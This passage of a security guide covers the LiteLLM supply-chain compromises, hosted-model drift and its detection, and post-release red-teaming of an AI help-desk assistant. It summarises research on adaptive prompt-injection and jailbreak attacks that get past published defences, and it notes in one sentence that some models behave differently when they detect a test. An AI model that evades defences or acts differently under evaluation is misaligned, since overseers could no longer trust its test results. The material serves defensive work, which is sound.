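The last step should have failed because the attacker did not have the office laptop. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. Wang concedes that the rule might not have stopped the attacker anyway, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it. The company believes the attacker used several identities to make the activity harder to notice in the logs.

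A second login step did not protect the owner's account either, because GitHub treats this kind of token as proof that the user has already completed that step and does not ask for it again before sensitive changes.

The master key worked for 136 days after the team first noticed the leak. Revoking it in May would have prevented this route into the Agent Platform. A token that could only propose changes to a few repositories, instead of one with an owner's powers, would have given the attacker much less access. Adopters could not have made either fix, and none of their usual evidence about LiteLLM would have revealed the forgotten key.

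### How far version 1.107.0 spread

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the affected Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20. LiteLLM took longer to remove the images because it first had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Enterprise customers using its private registry were not affected.

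Wiz used public data on PyPI traffic to estimate that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of infected organisations is probably smaller, since one team's build system may download a package many times, and mirrors and security scanners download it too. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release when Martin's article appeared on October 26.

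The new malware also ran whenever Python started. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, the attacker added three files to the package without changing LiteLLM's application code. One started the theft, and another installed a loader that checked for new instructions every hour. Running `pip`, the usual Python installer, to check for the bad version would therefore start the malware again. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports Wiz's finding that the malware also read the proxy's database table of provider credentials.

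About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access.

### Which checks would have worked?

The table gives the likely result of eight checks if the help-desk team had used LiteLLM as its gateway and considered each malicious version as an update. "Documented" means someone reported the fact that decides the result, such as a mismatch or a group of users who escaped the attack. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the attack worked, but there is no report of anyone using the check.

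| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to an earlier version | Effective. Documented: the Docker image with pinned packages was unaffected | Effective. Documented: earlier versions were safe, and the warning concerned unpinned installations |
| Minimum release age of one day | Effective. Inferred from the time on PyPI | Effective. Inferred from the time on PyPI and Docker |
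| Signature | Little help. Inferred: LiteLLM started signing its images only afterwards | Ineffective. Documented: the genuine pipeline signed the release |
| Expected source repository | Uncertain. Inferred: the upload bypassed the build, but earlier releases may also have lacked a usable record | Effective for the Docker image. Documented: its build record named the lookalike repository |
| Comparison of package with source | Effective. Documented: the GitHub source lacked the malicious code | Effective. Documented: the official source lacked the malicious files |
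| Malware scan | Effective with at least one scanner. Documented, but only by its vendor | Probably effective with some scanners. Documented in a press report |
| Behavioural tests | Mostly ineffective. Inferred, though 1.82.8 could have crashed the test machine | Ineffective. Inferred: LiteLLM's own code worked as before |
| Restricted network access | Limits the theft. Inferred from where the malware sent data | Limits the theft. Inferred from where the malware sent data |

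Pinning has the strongest evidence because real users avoided the March attack that way. In October, the form of the pin mattered more. The attacker's release changed the Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, so a team whose system installed `main-stable` could have received the malware at its next restart, while a team that had pinned the image by digest would have kept the old one. Following the advice to use the official Docker image, which seemed safe after March, was therefore not enough in October.

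The download figures suggest that many users did not get the new version. The security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security. At an even rate, that would be about 237,000 downloads in the 104 minutes that version 1.107.0 was on PyPI, so roughly one download in five was malicious. The rest would have been older versions, many of them presumably pinned. This estimate is rough because traffic varies during the day.

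Pinning a version would not have helped a team that chose to upgrade to the newest LiteLLM at noon on October 21. Waiting a day before installing a new release would have protected that team, and it would also have covered the March attack, even on the longest estimate of the exposure.

The wait helps only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, the public warning came from a user, McMahon, whose computer had crashed. If every user had waited a day, that crash would not have happened, and a better-written version of the malware might have gone undetected for longer. In October, security companies found the malware by examining the release, which would have worked even if nobody had installed it.

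### What the October signature proved

LiteLLM had told users to verify its Docker images against a signing key that it had kept since March. For version 1.107.0, this check could show only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the image, which was true. IT-Administrator describes the packages as signed but manipulated. The attacker did not need to steal a publishing token, because LiteLLM's own workflow published them.

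The Docker image's build record was more useful than the signature on it, because the record named the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have caught it. The program would have had to check the location of the source code, since only that had changed. Checking which repository ran the release workflow, as trusted publishing does, would not have revealed the change, because the workflow ran in LiteLLM's own repository.

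Comparing the package with the source in the official repository would also have worked. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found a mismatch between the two in March. In October, the official source for version 1.107.0 was also clean. But a program that followed the build record to the lookalike repository might have found a match, because the pipeline had built the package from the source there.

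This comparison could produce false alarms for projects whose builds generate extra files. LiteLLM's audit suggests that it is practical for this package, since none of the 40 releases and images in the published list failed to match. But the company ran the audit itself, after the attack, so an adopter would want to test the comparison on a few old releases before letting it block anything.

### Scanners, tests and network limits

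Sonatype claims that its automatic scanner blocked the March versions within seconds. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies identified the October attack within six minutes of publication. Both reports support using malware scanning in a gate, but they come from or rely on companies that sell it, and neither gives a false-alarm rate. They also don't show that any given scanner would have caught either release.

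In the October attack, a customer whose gate received the scanner's verdicts automatically could have been protected earlier than someone who waited for the public announcement. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, more than an hour after the security companies are said to have found it. Socket published its alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41, when the package was no longer on PyPI but some Docker images were still available.

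A lookup in a vulnerability database would have been even slower. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, carried a copy of the Python community's official advisory for the March versions on March 25, a day after the upload.

Behavioural tests would have falsely reassured the help-desk team. The assistant would have answered the same questions correctly with version 1.107.0 installed, because the code that passes requests to the model was unchanged. Running the tests would also have started the malware on a machine that holds a provider's key, which it needs to call a real model. The team should therefore finish the package checks before it runs the evaluation scorecard, and give the test machine keys with low spending limits and no other access.

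Restricting the gateway's network access would have reduced the damage, though it would not have detected the attacks. A gateway needs to reach its model providers, its database and the company's own applications. It does not need to reach the domains that received the stolen data. Allowing only a list of exact addresses would have blocked those domains, but allowing any address containing "litellm" would not have, because both domains contained that name.

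Blocking outside addresses would have given only partial protection. The March malware could also spread between machines inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run a company's containers together, and this blocking does not prevent that. The October loader looked for its instructions on GitHub, which many companies allow, but it then had to download code from another server. An exact list of allowed addresses would have stopped that download. These limits also have to cover developers' computers and build machines, since the malware ran wherever someone installed the package.

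### When the gate's own tools are the way in

Attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token through a malicious version of Trivy, a scanner LiteLLM ran to make its releases safer. A scanner in a release gate is a dependency like any other, but it carries extra risk because it often runs alongside valuable credentials. LiteLLM pinned the packages in its Docker image but let its scanning script fetch the newest Trivy every time. Pinning Trivy too would have kept the malicious version out, unless LiteLLM had updated the pin during the attack.

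A team can usually pin a scanner to a fixed version and still keep its vulnerability data up to date. The team can also run the scanner in a separate job that has the files to examine but no publishing token, cloud password or signing key. In that job, a malicious scanner could still have given a false report, but it would have had no PyPI token to steal.

The October attack shows the need for a similar separation of powers among people and accounts. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release repository, but then failed because the attacker controlled an account that could switch them off. The help-desk team could use separate accounts for changing its gate's rules and for releasing software, and alert someone outside the release team whenever a rule changes. If an approval rule holds up urgent fixes, as one did at LiteLLM that week, the team can exempt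 one named release instead of relaxing the rule for all releases.

The two cases don't show how often any of these checks succeeds. Both involved the same project and malware that people found within hours, so a one-day wait looks more effective here than it would against a backdoor that goes undetected for months. Still, based on them, the help-desk team could reasonably handle its next LiteLLM update by waiting until the release reaches the required age, then comparing the package with the official source, then checking the exact repository name in any build record, and only then installing it on a machine that holds keys.

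## What must go on being tested after release?

The team has to keep testing the assistant's behaviour and checking its components, because a version that passed the gate can become unsafe even if the team hasn't changed it. Some faults will still reach users, so the team also needs a quick way to find and withdraw a bad version.

### Why a pass expires

A pass applies to one assembly on the day of the test. The table lists four things that can change afterwards and, for each, the signal that should prompt repeating the release checks.

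| What changes | Example | Signal that reopens the gate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | A researcher reports a flaw in the search package | A new advisory matches the bill of materials | Dependency checks, then the scorecard on the fixed version |
| The hosted model | The provider alters the model behind the same address | A provider's notice, or different answers to a fixed set of prompts | The full scorecard |
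| Retrieved data | Staff rewrite part of the manual | A new digest for a document or the index | Search and prompt-injection tests |
| Attackers' methods | Someone finds an attack that the tests lack | A bug report, a published attack or a suspicious tool call | Injection tests, with the new attack added |

A changed tool description should reopen the gate too.

The advisory check takes the least computation because it doesn't run the model. A program can compare the stored bills of materials with the vulnerability databases every day. The comparison should cover every version still in use, since some employees may be running an old one.

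Retrieved data changes most often. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model's training data stays fixed after training, while the documents a tool searches can change continuously. An outside source can also change how it cleans or formats its data without publishing a new version. If the help-desk company edits its manuals every hour, it can't run the full scorecard after each edit. It could instead scan each new page for instructions aimed at the model, ask a few questions about the page, and run the larger search and injection tests overnight.

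### Faults behind an unchanged address

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a hosted model can get worse without anyone meaning to change it. Three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | What went wrong | Began | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Deployed from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
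| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code had obvious errors | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Customers who bought access through Amazon's Bedrock service were less affected, with misrouted requests peaking at 0.18%.

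A short test could easily have missed the early stage of this fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 20 independent requests has only about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. If 16% go there, the chance is about 97%. Real tests would have been less predictable, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One test session might have hit the fault repeatedly while another never did.

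Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A second set of faults, in 2026, came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes made in March and April:

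- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the decision after 34 days because users preferred better answers.
- A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test.
- A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of answers and made the model's coding worse.

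None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies' programs use. A customer who tested Claude only through the API would have missed the problems its developers were having with Claude Code. The help-desk team should therefore test with the same product and settings that its users have.

### How often do hosted models drift?

The best-known study of behavioural drift is weak evidence of how often drift happens. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its coding result fell from 52% to 10% and its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Chishti and colleagues cite the coding result as drift without a version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions.

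The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study's coding test checked whether an answer would run exactly as written, not whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so a correct answer could fail. This change would still have broken a program that ran the answers directly, but it didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at coding.

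Chen and colleagues measured how often the same version of a model gave a different answer when asked the same question again, which many later studies leave out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of a few percentage points between two dates may therefore be ordinary variation.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model endpoints, the addresses programs send requests to, for unannounced changes every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be more stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check these results against. Two providers they contacted declined to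 give details, although one said it made changes regularly.

In a later test, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found changes more often, with lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. For one of the eight, the hosting company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The sample over-represented cheap endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models.

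Pinning a model to a dated version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August 2026. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary care. An average over all the questions could have hidden these changes. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the provider also controls the software that runs the model.

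*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an even sharper change in a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The study measured how strongly a grading model's preferences influenced an agent. The effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but that is an inference, and a fault in the test program could also produce a score of exactly zero eight times.

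Model names that include "latest" carry more risk because providers intend to change which model they refer to. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used the same 14 opening prompts in August and October 2025 to test how `gpt-5-chat-latest` responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. In August, harmful responses such as encouraging a delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing. By October, helpful responses were more common by a similar margin. The small sample and the use of a model as grader leave some doubt about the exact ratios. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same under the same grading, so a change in the test is a less likely explanation for the shift.

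An adopter can rarely confirm which model it is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined public documents from nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the provider's safety report. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model it runs by a digest.

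Moving to another host can also change a model's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI models by default, and that hosts may run the same weights at different numerical precisions. The help-desk team should treat a move between hosts as a new model version and run the full scorecard.

### Noticing a change between full tests

The simplest way to detect drift is to send the same requests at regular intervals and compare the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic for consecutive versions of a tool:

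D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are broad actions such as answering, refusing, passing the question to a person or using a tool. Suppose the help-desk assistant takes a different action on 16 of 200 requests after an update. D is then 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. If the old version took different actions on 5% of requests when the team ran it twice, the update probably caused only part of the 8%.

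A high value gives the team requests to inspect, 16 in this case, but it does not mean the update is bad, since the new actions may be better. D does not count a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because the action is "answer" in both cases. *RADE* therefore pairs the statistic with ordinary correctness tests.

Chauvin and colleagues' method is cheaper and more sensitive. It uses the model's probabilities for each likely next word or word fragment, which some providers return. Every hour, it sends the letter "x", asks for one word fragment in reply, and compares the average probabilities over time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question algebra test. In trials on smaller models, the method could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter,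 a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection* works without the model's token probabilities. It looks for short prompts that can produce either of two replies even on the model's least random setting. A small change to the model can make one of those replies disappear. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Neither method shows whether the assistant has become better or worse, or what caused the change, so an alarm is a reason to run the scorecard. Frequent checks need a strict rule for raising an alarm. If an hourly check gave a false alarm 1% of the time, the team would have to investigate about 88 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead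 adds up evidence over successive checks, using a statistical method that lets the team look at the results at any time.

### Testing every change or on a schedule

Testing every change catches the team's own mistakes before they reach users. It also makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because the team knows what it just changed. But it can't catch changes the team doesn't know about. Scheduled tests can catch those, though only after the changes have reached users.

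Suppose the help-desk assistant answers 400 questions a day and a provider's change spoils 5% of the answers, or 20 a day. A full scorecard run costs $40 and always detects the fault. If the change can happen at any time, the average wait for the next test is half the interval between tests.

| Schedule | Average wait | Bad answers before the test | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 70 | $2,080 |
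| Daily | 12 hours | 10 | $14,600 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | Fewer than 1 | $350,400 |

With one such fault a year, daily testing costs $12,520 more than weekly testing and prevents about 60 bad answers, or roughly $210 for each. That would be reasonable to pay to prevent the leak of a personal record, but too much to prevent a ticket with a missing field. Tests sometimes miss faults, so users would be exposed for longer than the table shows.

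The team can reduce the cost by running some tests less often than others. It could run a cheap drift monitor every hour, a short set of safety and format tests every day, and the full scorecard every month. It would also run the full scorecard immediately after an alarm from the monitor or a change to the model. Chishti and colleagues also see a need for tests that adapt to risk, but leave open how to design them.

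Abraham and Bucknall propose similar triggers for providers. Providers would have to fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its abilities or refusals, and update its documentation after a smaller drift in behaviour. They would also have to record any change to components such as the system prompt, safety filter or routing in a disclosure log. The proposed numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

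The team should also check its contracts before it automates any of this. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking or have broader terms about competing products that could discourage it.

### Attacking the tool after release

Drift monitors check for changes in the model, so they don't reveal a weakness that was present from the start. The team also needs to keep testing its own tool with attacks.

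Automated attack suites can handle the repetitive testing. NVIDIA's garak, an open-source scanner, sends a model many known attacks and uses detectors to evaluate the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building such tests, including attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. Both can run on a schedule and after each release. The team should run them against the complete assistant in a test environment with fake records. It should also keep adding new attacks, or the suite will test only for old weaknesses.

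Human red teamers can look for weaknesses particular to the company, such as a way to make the assistant treat an ordinary employee as a manager. Their time is expensive, so the team might reserve it for major releases and new tools that can read private data or send messages. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, brings in more people and continues between these exercises. Its rules should explicitly include prompt injection, and participants should get test accounts so they don't need to attack real employees' data.

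Monitoring tool calls can reveal attacks on the live assistant. A separate program checks each call against fixed rules before it runs. The program might block an attempt to close another employee's ticket, and alert a person if the assistant suddenly reads hundreds of records or contacts a new address. The log should include blocked calls because a successful attack may follow several failed ones. It will also contain employees' questions, so the company needs to decide in advance who may read it.

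Testers need to keep attacking a tool's defences after release because a defence can do very well against a fixed test and still fail against someone who studies the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences with attacks adapted to each one and got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

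In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers used automated search and human testers to adapt their attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

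These rates describe skilled attackers who could make many attempts, so they don't predict how often an ordinary attack on the help-desk assistant would succeed. But they show that zero successes against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security. The limits on the assistant's permissions still work when an injection gets past the model's defences.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

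### Turning a finding into a permanent test

When someone confirms a new failure, the team should add it to the scorecard so that a later version can't bring it back unnoticed. Suppose a bug bounty participant shows that text in an old manual can make the assistant reveal a colleague's phone number. The team could turn the report into a test like this:

1. Reproduce the failure several times on the affected version, and record the component versions and how often it occurs.
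2. Replace the real phone number with a fake one.
3. Write a grader that looks for the fake number in answers and tool calls, whatever wording the attack uses.
4. Check that the affected version fails the test and the corrected version passes.
5. Add variants, for example in another language or another part of the manual.

Step 4 needs more than one clean run. If the attack worked 20% of the time, the team would need 14 clean runs to bring the chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

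A permanent test is good at detecting when an old failure returns, but it gradually becomes a worse measure of overall quality because developers read the failed cases and change the prompt until those cases pass. If they add a rule against revealing phone numbers, the assistant may pass the phone number test and still reveal home addresses. Its score rises even though its general resistance to attack has hardly changed.

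*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent test set and a fresh one with different kinds of requests. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the developers had tuned the assistant to the old cases. Abraham and Bucknall recommend rotating test sets or letting qualified outsiders keep some questions private, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

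A familiar set of evaluations can miss regressions, as happened with the limit on answer length in Claude Code. Anthropic tested the new instruction for several weeks and found none. After complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

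Fresh cases are more useful when they resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared two kinds of tests with what happened when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. In real use, hateful content became 3.3 times as common, while content that helped with violent wrongdoing became less common. Simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of nine categories, and the other method in four. Nine categories are too few to measure the difference between the methods precisely.

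The help-desk team can collect fresh cases from questions that employees agree to share, after removing personal details. It should hide some of these cases from the people who write the prompts. Once a hidden case has helped fix a fault, the team can move it to the permanent set and replace it with a new one.

### Withdrawing a bad version

When an advisory, a test or a user's report reveals a serious fault in a component, the team first has to find every affected copy. It searches its bills of materials, including transitive dependencies, for the component's name, version and digest. It then matches the results with a separate list of where each release is running, because a bill of materials doesn't record that. The search should also cover test machines and developers' computers.

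The team can then limit the harm before it knows the full cause. If the assistant is leaking data through its email tool, the team can switch off that tool while employees keep searching the manuals. If the fault is in the model or a package that every answer depends on, the team may have to take the assistant offline or move to a fallback that has already passed the gate.

A rollback should restore a complete assembly, including the index that matches the old embedding model. The team also has to check the previous version against current advisories, because that version may contain a vulnerability that the bad release had fixed. The team may be unable to restore a hosted model, so it needs to keep testing its fallback.

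If the affected component was malicious or an attacker gained access through it, the team has to revoke every credential the component could read, including model keys and database passwords, because stolen credentials can still work after the software is rolled back. It should then try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. LiteLLM listed an exposed master key for revocation but left it active, which made the October attack possible. The new credentials should go only to clean machines, or the malware may steal them too.

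The team also needs to check the logs for harm that a rollback can't undo, such as emails already sent or records already changed. It may have to correct those records and tell the people affected.

A repaired version has to go through the gate again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025 appeared after engineers rewrote some code and removed a temporary fix from December 2024 that they thought they no longer needed. That fix had been hiding a deeper fault.
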